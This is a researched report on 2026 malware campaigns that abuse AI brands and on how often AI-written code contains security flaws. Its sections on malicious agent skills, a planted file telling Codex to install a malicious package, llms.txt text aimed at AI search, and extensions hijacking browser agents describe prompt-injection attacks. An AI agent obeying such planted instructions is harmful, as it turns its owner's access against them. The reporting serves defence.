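Criminals who don't want to set up companies can pay someone else to sign their malware. On 19 May 2026, two weeks before the London talk, Microsoft announced that it had disrupted a group it calls Fox Tempest, which sold this service. The group had obtained its certificates from Microsoft.

Fox Tempest obtained its certificates through Artifact Signing, a Microsoft cloud service that lets developers sign software with certificates valid for only 72 hours. Applicants have to pass an identity check, and Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), a technical account of the case, concluded that the group had very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group set up hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and created more than a thousand certificates.

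Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), published the same day, refers instead to "fabricated identities" and the impersonation of legitimate organizations. If an identity was fabricated, the identity check approved somebody who didn't exist. The check may have correctly matched documents to a real person who knew nothing about it if the identity was stolen. The group may have used both kinds of identity.

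The service had operated since at least May 2025 through a website called SignSpace. Customers uploaded malware, and the site signed it using certificates that Fox Tempest controlled. In February 2026, after Microsoft had begun closing accounts and revoking certificates, the group switched to giving customers access to ready-made virtual machines (computers simulated on a hosting company's servers), where they could upload files and get signed copies back.

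Fox Tempest charged $5,000 to $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. Its order form was in English and Russian. Zhao and colleagues put the typical price of a one-year certificate at about $500. Fox Tempest's customers were presumably paying to avoid the identity check and the work of replacing revoked certificates.

The 72-hour limit prevented criminals from signing new files with an expired certificate, but timestamped signatures made before it expired can remain valid. Frequent replacement also helps the criminals, because revoking a certificate affects only the files signed during its short life.

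Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group, was using the service by June 2025. It had Fox Tempest sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, then bought advertisements that sent people searching for Teams to a fake download page. The installer put a backdoor called Oyster on the computer, and in some cases the group then deployed Rhysida, a ransomware program that encrypts and steals files. Other customers distributed infostealers, and some signed malware posed as AI tools. Microsoft also traced cryptocurrency payments that connected Fox Tempest to criminals who deploy the Qilin, Akira and INC ransomware, with proceeds in the millions of dollars.

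Microsoft cited attacks on the British Library and Seattle-Tacoma International Airport to show what Rhysida can do. Those attacks took place in 2023 and 2024, before the earliest date Microsoft gives for the signing service, so they are not evidence of harm that Fox Tempest enabled.

Microsoft sued in a New York federal court, targeting Fox Tempest's infrastructure and naming Vanilla Tempest as a co-conspirator. The company seized the SignSpace website, took hundreds of virtual machines offline and blocked access to a site that held the service's code. It also said it had removed fraudulent accounts and strengthened its identity checks. By then it had revoked more than a thousand certificates. The security company Resecurity helped with the investigation, and Microsoft was also working with the FBI and Europol.

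Microsoft cited criminals' complaints about problems with the service as evidence that the disruption had worked. It acknowledged that Fox Tempest was trying to move its customers to another code-signing service. No arrests or court judgment appear to have been made public since. Without figures on how much signed malware circulated before and after May 2026, it is hard to tell whether the disruption reduced the total or moved it elsewhere.

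The Fox Tempest case shows that Microsoft's own identity checks failed repeatedly in a service meant to help people trust software. No public evidence connects Fox Tempest to JustAskJacky, whose known revoked certificates all came from Sectigo.

### How signatures help investigators

Signing also carries a risk for attackers, because it leaves a company name on every file. Unit 42 used these names to connect campaigns that otherwise looked unrelated. If two companies have signed the same code, the same people probably control both, and other programs signed by either company become suspect. Using this method along with advertising records and company registers, Unit 42 found 81 organizations that had signed such trojans.

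A shared signer is weaker evidence of a link between programs when criminals buy signatures, since unrelated customers of a service like Fox Tempest may share one. Investigators can also disagree about whether programs are linked. Unit 42 places Global Tech Allies, which signed the recipe program, in the same group as PDF Editor's signers, while Walton saw no connection between the two programs.

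In May 2026, Unit 42 reported that the groups it tracked had begun to move away from signing their programs. It suggested that the risk of exposing a whole campaign through its signers may now outweigh the benefit of looking legitimate.

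## How fake AI products reach users

On 8 June 2026, five days after the London talk, Microsoft's threat-intelligence team published *AI brands as bait*, an analysis of four campaigns that used AI products to attract victims. Two offered malicious downloads, one through search results and one through advertising. The other two used phishing emails.

JustAskJacky had its own name and worked as advertised. Most of these lures borrowed a familiar name, and Microsoft didn't report that either download worked as promised. The downloads may not have needed to work, because both delivered an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser sessions and other valuable data. An infostealer can do this in minutes, while a backdoor becomes more useful the longer it stays installed.

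### The fake DeepSeek repository

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, previewed its V4 model on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek lets people download its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the models on their own computers. Many of those people would look first on GitHub, where developers publish code in collections called repositories. DeepSeek had a repository there for its older V2 model but did not publish one for V4.

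Within hours of the preview, an attacker spent about 45 minutes creating a GitHub organization called DeepSeek-V4, a repository and a page with two downloads. The repository had DeepSeek's whale logo, copied from the V2 repository, and real test scores from the official announcement. It also had tags such as "deepseek-v4-download", which someone looking for an installer might search for.

Each download was a 102 MB compressed archive. The user had to unpack it and run the program inside, which was disguised as an installer. The program was a loader, a program that fetches other malware, and it installed an infostealer called Vidar. Microsoft's security software recorded the first victim's download about four hours after the attacker set up the page.

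Anyone who looked through the repository could have spotted the fraud. It had no model code, only a description, a license, a text file and two nearly empty folders. One author had made all nine changes in one burst on 24 April. But GitHub puts downloads on a separate page, so a visitor could get the archive without opening a folder. The repository also looked popular. Within four days it had 91 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 27 forks, which are copies in other people's accounts. Microsoft could not confirm how many of these were genuine.

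On 28 April, Microsoft searched for the model as an interested user might.

| Service | Search | Where the malicious repository appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | DeepSeek-V4 installer | The only result |
| GitHub | DeepSeek V4 install | The only result |
| GitHub | DeepSeek V4 | Second of 169 results |
| Bing | Deepseek v4 weights github | First, above the official page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
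| Google | DeepSeek v4 weights github | With two of its forks, three of the top four results |

Microsoft owns both GitHub, which hosted the malware, and Bing, which ranked it first for some searches. GitHub removed the repository, the organization and the attacker's account after Microsoft's investigators reported them.

The choice of searches makes the results look somewhat worse than they were. Both web searches included the word "github", which favors pages on GitHub, and DeepSeek had no V4 page there to compete. Microsoft published no result for a plain search for "DeepSeek V4" on Bing or Google. Still, people add "github" when they want code, and a high ranking can reassure them. John Bruggeman, a security executive at the IT company CBTS, argued in ITPro's *Hackers are capitalizing on AI hype to ramp up social engineering attacks* that the search results "added legitimacy to the malware".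 The same article put the case under a heading about malvertising (malicious advertising), but Microsoft had seen no paid advertising and specifically declined to call the case malvertising.

The attacker also repeated the fake repository's promotional text in a file called llms.txt. Some website owners add this file to describe their site in plain text that a language model can read easily. If someone asked an AI search engine where to download DeepSeek V4, the engine might read the file and recommend the repository.

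Microsoft listed AI-assisted search among the ways people found the page, but its published tests covered only GitHub, Bing and Google, so they don't show whether llms.txt brought in any victims. The high rankings have simpler explanations, since the repository's name matched the search exactly and GitHub had no competing official repository.

### One loader under many product names

The attacker replaced the archives at least twice in three days, which changed their hashes but not their names or the download page. The program inside was easier to track because Microsoft found the same loader file under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi, Gemma, Manus AI and several other AI products.

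Microsoft first saw this loader on 12 April, twelve days before DeepSeek previewed V4, and last saw it on 21 May. Because the loader already existed, an attacker needed only a new file name and a convincing page to exploit interest in a new model. This helps explain how the DeepSeek repository went up so fast.

One of the names was FraudGPT, a chatbot that its sellers marketed to criminals. The attackers were apparently targeting would-be criminals, who are unlikely to report an infection, as well as employees looking for a work assistant.

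A shared loader doesn't prove that one group ran every lure, because criminals sell loaders to each other. Microsoft described a rotating "ecosystem" and said that the security companies Trend Micro, Zscaler and Huntress had documented parts of it.

Similar downloads kept appearing after GitHub removed the DeepSeek page. In August, *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (Markovic, 2026) covered Sophos research on infostealers that posed as Perplexity, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. In October, *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) described another set of fake AI downloads on GitHub, this time with signed files.

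The security company ANY.RUN runs a sandbox, an isolated computer on which customers can safely open suspicious files and links. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports that ANY.RUN analyzed 1,258 submissions in which fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides stole company passwords and browser sessions. This figure gives some idea of the volume of attacks, but it is not a count of victims, because several people may submit the same file and someone who submits a file already suspects it.

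### An "AI plugin" advertised on film-streaming sites

The advertising campaign probably began on websites that stream films for free. A visitor who clicked on the video player or a popup could end up on a page advertising free, high-quality video through the "Awesome AI Windows Plugin", which doesn't exist. The downloaded file had a name similar to that of Flux Pro AI, a real tool for making images and video, and came from a GitHub repository with "movie" in its name.

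When the user ran the file, a window appeared with a box marked "Continue". The program did nothing suspicious until the user clicked the box. Microsoft believes this was meant to defeat automated analysis, in which a system runs a file and records what it does. A system that can't click the box would record nothing suspicious.

After the click, the program saved a copy of Python, a common programming language, and a malicious script disguised as a license file. The script contacted the attacker's server and loaded more malware, ending with Vidar. The original file had a valid signature, bought from Fox Tempest's signing service. JustAskJacky uses Node.js in much the same way as this program used Python.

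On 13 March 2026, a single run of this campaign targeted more than 66,000 devices. Microsoft revoked the certificate, and GitHub removed the repository. Microsoft recorded the download address in use only on 13 and 14 March, but the server that supplied the next stage was still being detected on 20 May, so the attackers could have kept using it with other downloads.

The figure of 66,000 is for devices targeted. Microsoft didn't say how many of their users ran the program and clicked "Continue", though it said campaigns of this kind infect tens to hundreds of thousands of devices. It also said most of the affected devices probably belonged to consumers, which makes sense given where the advertisements ran. An infostealer on a home computer can take work passwords saved in the browser, but Microsoft didn't say how often this happened.

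Microsoft attributes the campaign to a group it calls Storm-3075, an initial access broker that breaks into computers and passes the access to other criminals. The group appears to deliver malware for several customers. Besides Vidar, Microsoft saw it distribute another infostealer called Lumma, a program called Hijack Loader, and Oyster, the backdoor that the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest hid in fake Teams installers. The same advertisement could therefore lead to a few stolen passwords or a much more serious attack, depending on which customer's malware it delivered.

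The campaign only weakly supports the claim that AI adoption creates openings for attackers. Its victims wanted to watch films, and a "video plugin" with no mention of AI might have worked about as well. The manual finder that JustAskJacky's operators advertised on Google had nothing to do with AI either.

### Two phishing emails with different targets

On 5 May 2026, Microsoft detected 4,500 emails with "ChatGPT" as the sender's name, nearly all to recipients in South Africa. They belonged to a larger campaign that sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day to people there and in Switzerland and Austria. The message said the recipient's ChatGPT Plus subscription would drop to the free plan unless they updated their payment method within seven days.

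The button in the email led through a customer-management service, an Amazon address that tracks clicks, and a link shortener before reaching the phishing page, which was probably hosted on a hacked website. This detour helps the email get past filters that check only the first address, because that address belongs to a legitimate company. The page asked for the victim's name and address, then for their card number, expiry date and security code.

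The Claude campaign ran from 20 to 22 April and reached people at more than 2,000 organizations. Most were in the United States or Britain, and 56% of the campaign was aimed at the information technology sector. The emails appeared to come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They said that the recipient had broken the company's usage rules and that Claude's features would be limited during a review. An attached PDF "appeal form" contained a link. Anyone who followed it had to pass a verification check and copy an access code before reaching the final page.

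That page was offline when Microsoft examined the campaign. Microsoft inferred from shared web addresses and similar redirects that victims would have seen a Microsoft sign-in page run by the attackers. Such a page passes whatever the victim types to the real Microsoft site and completes the login. It then keeps the access token, which shows that the user has already signed in. An attacker can use the token to get into the account without entering the password or a one-time code.

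The inference is reasonable, but Microsoft went further in its heading, stating that the campaign "collected credentials and access tokens". Microsoft gave no number of stolen accounts for this campaign or stolen cards for the other.

If Microsoft is right, the Claude email was a way into the victim's Microsoft account, which at many companies holds email and documents. An employer whose worker fell for it would need to search its own accounts for an intruder. The ChatGPT email was an attempt to get money and would mostly have harmed the cardholder, so an employer may only need to tell a worker who fell for it to call their bank.

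AI adoption matters more here than on the film sites. People who have never used Claude have little reason to appeal against losing it, so the email is more likely to work as Claude gains subscribers. The same is true of any popular subscription. In a September article promoting its security products, Microsoft compared AI lures to fake invoices and shipping notices and concluded, "What has changed is the wrapper." That comparison doesn't show whether AI lures add to the total number of attacks or replace older ones.

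### Brand abuse and compromised products

Microsoft said none of the four campaigns involved a break-in at the companies whose names the attackers used. The fake DeepSeek repository posed no danger to people who got the model from DeepSeek's official page. If attackers had altered the official release, people who used that page would have received the malware.

Some other campaigns are harder to classify because the attackers put their lures on the AI companies' own websites. For example, Claude users can publish a conversation at a claude.ai address. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June, in *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign*, that attackers were using these shared chats to deceive software developers. The attackers used a technique called ClickFix, in which they persuade people to run a malicious command themselves, often by presenting it as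 an installation step or a security check.

In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used* described a fake guide to installing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that was also hosted at a genuine claude.ai address. The attackers promoted it with a Google ad, and it delivered malware that steals data from Macs and lets the attackers control them remotely. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reported a similar scheme on OpenAI's site, where attackers used ChatGPT's custom chatbot feature to create "Plus 5.6", a chatbot whose name sounded like an official model's. It sent users to a fake security check that told them to run a Windows command.

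The attackers used features that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to customers, so they didn't need to break into either company. Users who checked the web address would have seen the real one, so checking didn't protect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had more power to stop these lures than DeepSeek had over a page on GitHub, because they could delete the lures themselves.

In October, attackers tampered with a copy of a real extension that puts Claude Code inside Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor's extension marketplace offered the malicious version for about 11 hours on 29 October. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, classed this as a supply-chain attack, in which attackers interfere with software somewhere between its maker and its users.

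Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) summarized the editor company's security notice. The extension collected details about the computer and tried to set up remote access through SSH, a standard tool for logging in to another machine. It tried to add the attacker's login key and then open a connection from inside the network, much as JustAskJacky's backdoor does. To keep the connection going, it also tried to create a scheduled task on Windows or the equivalent on a Mac. The news site BleepingComputer reported that up to 5,000 developers were exposed, but Cursor's notice gave no number.

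According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), an Anthropic employee said the versions on Anthropic's official channels were unaffected. So Anthropic's brand was abused again, but this was much closer to a real compromise for users, because people who already had the genuine extension could have received the backdoor through an update, without searching for anything or trusting a stranger's page.

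### Browser extensions that read AI chats

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside a browser such as Chrome or Edge. Many AI assistants are extensions that open as a panel beside the web page. They ask for permission to read the pages a user visits so they can summarize or rewrite them, and a malicious extension can use the same permission to spy on the user.

In March 2026, Microsoft described fake AI assistants that had collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the addresses of nearly every page they visited. Outside reports put the total at about 900,000 installations. Microsoft's own data showed activity at more than 20,000 organizations, though one employee might be enough for an organization to be counted.

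The makers had copied a legitimate assistant from the company AITOPIA. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* found that the copies offered the same chat panel but also carried out the theft. Because users got a working assistant, the copies resemble JustAskJacky more than the fake DeepSeek installer.

The extensions, by contrast, came from the Chrome Web Store, Google's official source, which Edge users can also install from. They needed no administrator's password or scheduled task, since a browser loads its extensions whenever it starts. Users could at first turn off data collection, but later updates turned it back on.

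A browser extension normally can't run other programs on the computer, so it is less powerful than JustAskJacky's backdoor. It may still expose sensitive information, because office workers do much of their work in the browser and their chats with AI assistants may contain source code, draft contracts or unannounced company plans.

Microsoft also saw some agentic browsers download these extensions without their users' explicit approval. An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that can take actions as well as answer questions. Microsoft took the downloads as a sign of how convincing the extensions' names and descriptions were. It didn't name the browsers or say how often this happened. Advice to employees about choosing extensions would not have helped in those cases.

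On 29 June, Microsoft (2026) reported on a browser extension called "Search for perplexity ai", which imitated the AI search engine Perplexity and made itself the browser's default search tool. Whatever the user typed in the address bar went to the attacker's server one character at a time, before the user pressed Enter. The server recorded the search, and the browser then went to a real search engine, so the user saw normal results.

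The extension did all this with functions that browsers provide for legitimate search tools. Its makers had included a copy of their server's code, perhaps by accident, which showed that the server was designed to log every request. Microsoft found no definite evidence that the extension stole passwords. Google removed it from the store, but Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk.

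Store reviews can also miss changes to an extension that takes instructions from its maker's server. *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* (Underhill, 2026) described 30 fake AI assistants that the security company LayerX had linked to one campaign. A remote server controlled some of their behavior, so their makers could change it without submitting a new version to the store.

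An extension can collect users' AI conversations without imitating another product. By late July, researchers had found that "Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain", which had about 100,000 users, was collecting prompts and answers from nine AI services. According to ThreatCluster's *Chrome Extension Steals AI Prompts from 100k Users Across Multiple Platforms*, its privacy declaration listed no data collection. Checking for a misspelled brand or a strange web address would not have exposed it.

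So far, these extensions have mostly monitored users. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports on a demonstration in which an extension could manipulate the AI agents in Chrome, Edge and three other products. This was research, with no known victims, but it suggests how an extension that reads a user's email might also be able to send email.

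### Skills that instruct an AI agent

People can also add functions to an AI agent by installing a "skill". *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a skill as a text file of instructions that the agent carries out using its owner's permissions. A skill might contain steps for filling in a company's expense form. A malicious one might direct the agent to fetch further instructions from an attacker's website.

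A fake installer has to get its own malicious program past the computer's defenses, but a malicious skill may contain only ordinary written instructions for the agent to carry out. The agent may already have access to the owner's files and passwords and be logged in to their accounts. Unit 42 found that skills for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, were not isolated from the agent, so a malicious skill could act through any account the agent was using.

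Malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, almost immediately. In early February 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it had analyzed were malicious. ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked.

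Two of the five posed as assistants for financial traders and installed infostealers on Macs. A setup step that they presented as required sent the agent to a web page with a malicious command. A third contained 22 MB of meaningless characters after its malicious instructions, to make the file too large for many scanners to check.

The other two had no conventional malware to detect. One offered advice on banks and brokers. On each use, it downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from its maker's server and instructed the agent to recommend them using links that earned the maker a commission. The user would have seen this as the agent's own advice. The second got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to push up the price of a token that the skill's maker had bought cheaply. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts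 involved.

Reviewing a skill once isn't enough if the skill relies on something its maker can change later. Hoppe describes a test from June 2026 in which a security company published a harmless-looking skill containing a link. The skill passed every check, and the company then replaced the content behind the link. The company had a commercial interest in a dramatic result, but Hoppe confirmed parts of its account from public records on GitHub.

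Criminals have used similar timing. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that steals passwords. The security company Zenity Labs counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of these copies. The number of victims could be far lower, because some downloads may have happened before the malicious code was added, and one person or automated system can download a skill many times.

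By October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) had analyzed 35,878 skills and found that some hid instructions from the people checking them. At the end of November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported on fake skills and plugins for Claude Code. Developers are attractive targets because their GitHub accounts may let an attacker alter software that other people use.

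All of these add-ons worked only after a person or a browser installed them. In a case published on 22 October, the security company Forever Security found a file in a Downloads folder with instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package. That attack could work without anyone adding a skill, as long as the agent read the file and followed the instructions.

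## How often AI-written code is flawed

The most likely source for Bradshaw's claim that nearly half of AI code contains flaws is Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in software. In a July 2025 press release, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*, Veracode reported that language models had introduced a security flaw in 45% of test cases. The full headline included the phrase "nearly half of all development tasks", and Veracode's technology chief, Jens Wessling, said "nearly half the time".

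A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its owner didn't intend, such as showing one customer's orders to another. The program may otherwise work perfectly.

### What Veracode tested

Veracode wrote 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python and C#. Each task gave a model some code with a missing part that a programmer could write either securely or insecurely. More than 100 models attempted the tasks, and Veracode checked their answers for flaws with its own static scanner.

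Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, a month after the London talk, tested models on tasks covering four kinds of weakness. The models handled two kinds well and two badly.

| Weakness | What can go wrong | Average pass rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | Text that a visitor types changes the program's request to its database | 83% |
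| Cross-site scripting | Text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A visitor adds false entries to the program's activity record | 12% |

The overall pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the first study. This average depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode tested. It would have been roughly 85% with only cryptography and SQL injection, and roughly 14% with only the other two weaknesses.

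The choice of model made less difference than the programming language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 new models, with 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for coding did no better than general ones. The previous year's best model had scored higher, at 72%, according to Veracode's infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). The average score was 63% for Python and 30% for Java, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

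Veracode reports an average pass rate of 56% overall, but 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. If every model belongs to one of those groups, the overall average can't be 56%. Veracode elsewhere describes the 56% as an average across more than 100 models and four years, so the size groups may cover only some of those models. On these figures, the failure rate is between 44% and 49%, or nearly half of the tests.

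### An example of cross-site scripting

Suppose a shop's website shows customer reviews, and the program adds each reviewer's name to the page like this:

`"<p>" + name + "</p>"`

The `<p>` and `</p>` tags mark where a paragraph starts and ends. A reviewer could enter her name as `<b>Ana</b>`, and the page would show it in bold, because the browser treats `<b>` as an instruction. A reviewer could enter a script the same way, and it would run in the browser of everyone who read the review. The script might take over their logins or send them to a malicious download.

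A secure version needs one more step:

`"<p>" + escapeHtml(name) + "</p>"`

The added function replaces the angle brackets with codes that browsers display as ordinary characters. Readers would then see `<b>Ana</b>` as she typed it.

A developer who tests the page with a normal name will probably not notice the difference between the two versions. Veracode says the pass rate is low because some weaknesses depend on how users' text moves through a program. A model completing one fragment may not have the code that shows the name came from a stranger. SQL injection is easier to avoid because the standard defense looks much the same in every program, so a model can learn it as a pattern.

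The same lack of context affects the test, because in a real program other code may already have removed the angle brackets before the name reaches this line, making the missing step harmless.

### Why 44% of tests is not 44% of code

Veracode tested models only on tasks in which they could introduce a known weakness. Much of programmers' work, such as changing the color of a button or correcting a tax rate, doesn't usually involve passwords or text entered by strangers, so it offers no such opportunity.

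A hypothetical company makes 1,000 code changes with AI, and 100 of them involve a security-sensitive choice like those in Veracode's tests. If the AI gets 44% of those choices wrong, 44 changes are flawed, or 4.4% of the total. If 300 changes involved such a choice, 132 would be flawed, or 13.2%. Calculating the real share requires knowing how often these choices come up, which Veracode didn't measure.

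Veracode's infographic contains the mistake that this example is meant to prevent. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of new code at organizations that use it, then adds that the "same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase". Bradshaw's wording has the same problem, at least as Infosecurity Magazine quoted it.

The 4.4% could also be too low. The other 900 changes may contain flaws that Veracode didn't test for, such as a page that fails to check whether a visitor is allowed to see it.

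Other tests limited to security-sensitive requests also produce high failure rates. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 pieces of code from seven models, mostly older or smaller ones. The rate ranged from 25% for cryptography to 87% for arithmetic that can produce a number too large for the space that holds it. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose scanner they used, but they warned against extending the result to all uses of AI.

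*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 security-related requests. Between 31% and 54% of their first drafts passed two scanners with no issues flagged. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, which fits Veracode's view that general progress in AI doesn't automatically make code safer.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

A harder test appeared in October 2026, and its results look much worse. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) began with 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' own software. The researchers removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked AI agents to write it again, using a description that covered what the software should do but never mentioned security.

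The researchers turned each vulnerability into three tasks, for a total of 450. In the smallest, the agent filled in one or more functions, short sections of code that each do one job. In the other two, it wrote whole files or rebuilt a large part of the project. The researchers then ran two sets of hidden tests. One checked whether the code worked, and the other attacked the running program.

The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attacks for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score.

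Code can work well and still be dangerous. In one case, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to rebuild a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used a file reader in a mode that lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates, which an attacker can abuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same reader's safe mode and passed.

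The benchmark's scores are so much lower than Veracode's 56% partly because the researchers chose hard cases. They ranked public vulnerabilities by the size of the project and of the eventual fix, then drew from the hardest in each language. They also covered 24 classes of weakness instead of four. Agents did best at memory safety, which includes checking that data fits in the space set aside for it. In that class, 34% of their attempts both worked and were secure, compared with less than 1% for flaws that reveal information to the wrong people. A programmer can see from the code that a bounds check is missing, but has to know something about the business to decide which customer details a page should hide.

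The scoring is stricter too. Veracode reported security separately from whether the code was valid, while this benchmark gives no credit for secure code that doesn't work. It also counts missing answers as failures, including some Claude Fable 5 attempts that Anthropic's safety system rejected.

The models may also have learned the original vulnerable code in training. The researchers' experts examined failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had often reproduced the original software from memory, including the flaw. This could also happen in ordinary work, but it is more likely in a benchmark made from known vulnerabilities.

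The amount of code an agent has to write doesn't seem to explain the flaws. Agents produced working code less often when they had to rebuild a large part of a project than when they filled in functions, but their combined scores stayed level or rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent with more freedom can design its own checks, while one filling in a function may follow the surrounding code and repeat the old mistake.

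Some of the failures occurred because the requests didn't ask for secure code. When the researchers retested four of the models with one added sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. So the 25.1% describes what happens when users don't mention security, but even with the reminder, none of the four got half of the tasks right. Blain and Noiseux saw a much smaller effect with older models, whose average rate of flawed code fell from 64.8% to 60.8% with security instructions.

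### AI-written code in real projects

Studies of published code avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but researchers must first identify which code AI wrote. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". A static scanner found a recognized weakness in 12.1% of the files.

The 12.1% figure represents 861 of 7,117 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript combined. Surikov's summary gives it as the Python rate, but the Python rates were higher, at 16.2% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for GitHub Copilot. The JavaScript rates were about 9%, and ChatGPT's TypeScript rate was 2.5%.

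Schreiber and Tippe's sample is old and unusual. They collected it in February 2024, and over 90% of it came from ChatGPT. They acknowledged that people who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be students or beginners, and the sample didn't include companies' private code. They also treated everything after the comment as AI-written, but the first flaw was typically 43 lines below the comment, so a person may have written some of the flawed code.

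The scanner could have made the rate too high or too low. Some of the weaknesses it reported, such as failing to close a file after use, rarely help an attacker. But scanners have trouble detecting when a page that should require a password doesn't. The 12.1% is a rough estimate for one kind of public code in early 2024, and is no more suitable than 45% as a rate for all AI code.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined whole applications and got a far higher figure. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and letting AI write nearly all of it. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, an AI app builder, had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly chose 200 of those with a working public website and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 (91%).

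The team audited each application with four combinations of AI tools and instructions, which together produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. An AI agent tested whether each one was exploitable, partly by sending harmless requests to the live website. Two researchers then checked the remaining candidates and kept the 1,186 flaws they both agreed on, rating about two thirds of them high or critical.

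The same 1,186 flaws come to only 0.41 per 1,000 lines of code, or about one per 2,400 lines. Larger applications had more flaws, but fewer per line. An application needs only one flaw to count toward the 91%, so that figure is a poor guide to a typical piece of AI-written code.

A low flaw rate per change can produce a high rate per application, as in the example of the hypothetical company from earlier. If 4.4% of changes are flawed and the flaws occur independently, an application built from 50 changes has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.956^50) of containing at least one flawed change. I chose both inputs for illustration, so the closeness to 91% is a coincidence.

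A caption in the press article *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) misreports the 91% finding as nine in ten of "more than 9 000" AI-generated applications. Deng and colleagues collected that many, but the 91% refers only to the 200 they audited.

### Is human-written code any better?

None of these rates shows that AI writes worse code than people do. Deng and colleagues did not put human-written applications through the same audit. They list industry figures in which each type of flaw is much rarer, but caution that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Four AI auditors might also find many flaws in small websites that people built in a hurry.

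The benchmarks use real software, so they can be mistaken for a comparison with people. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) used 186 tasks based on features that human programmers had first written insecurely and later fixed. The best combination of model and agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet from 2025, produced working code for 57% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%.

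The human programmers would have scored zero on security, because the researchers chose only features whose first versions were insecure. That doesn't make the AI better than the programmers, who presumably wrote many other features safely. The Last Secure Code Benchmark's tasks drawn from public vulnerabilities have the same bias. A fair comparison would give people and AI the same tasks, all new to both.

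Studies with volunteers come closer to this, but Schreiber and Tippe describe two with conflicting results. In one, by Perry and colleagues, people using Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group and were more confident in their work. Schreiber and Tippe report that in the other, by Sandoval and colleagues, people with AI help wrote more secure code. Blain and Noiseux instead say the Sandoval study found that people who accepted suggestions without review introduced more vulnerabilities than those who wrote code themselves. Both studies date from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

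It is also getting harder to separate human flaws from AI flaws, because agents copy from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was not. They used 20 pairs from real C and C++ projects, with models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, the agents' rate of secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure versions.

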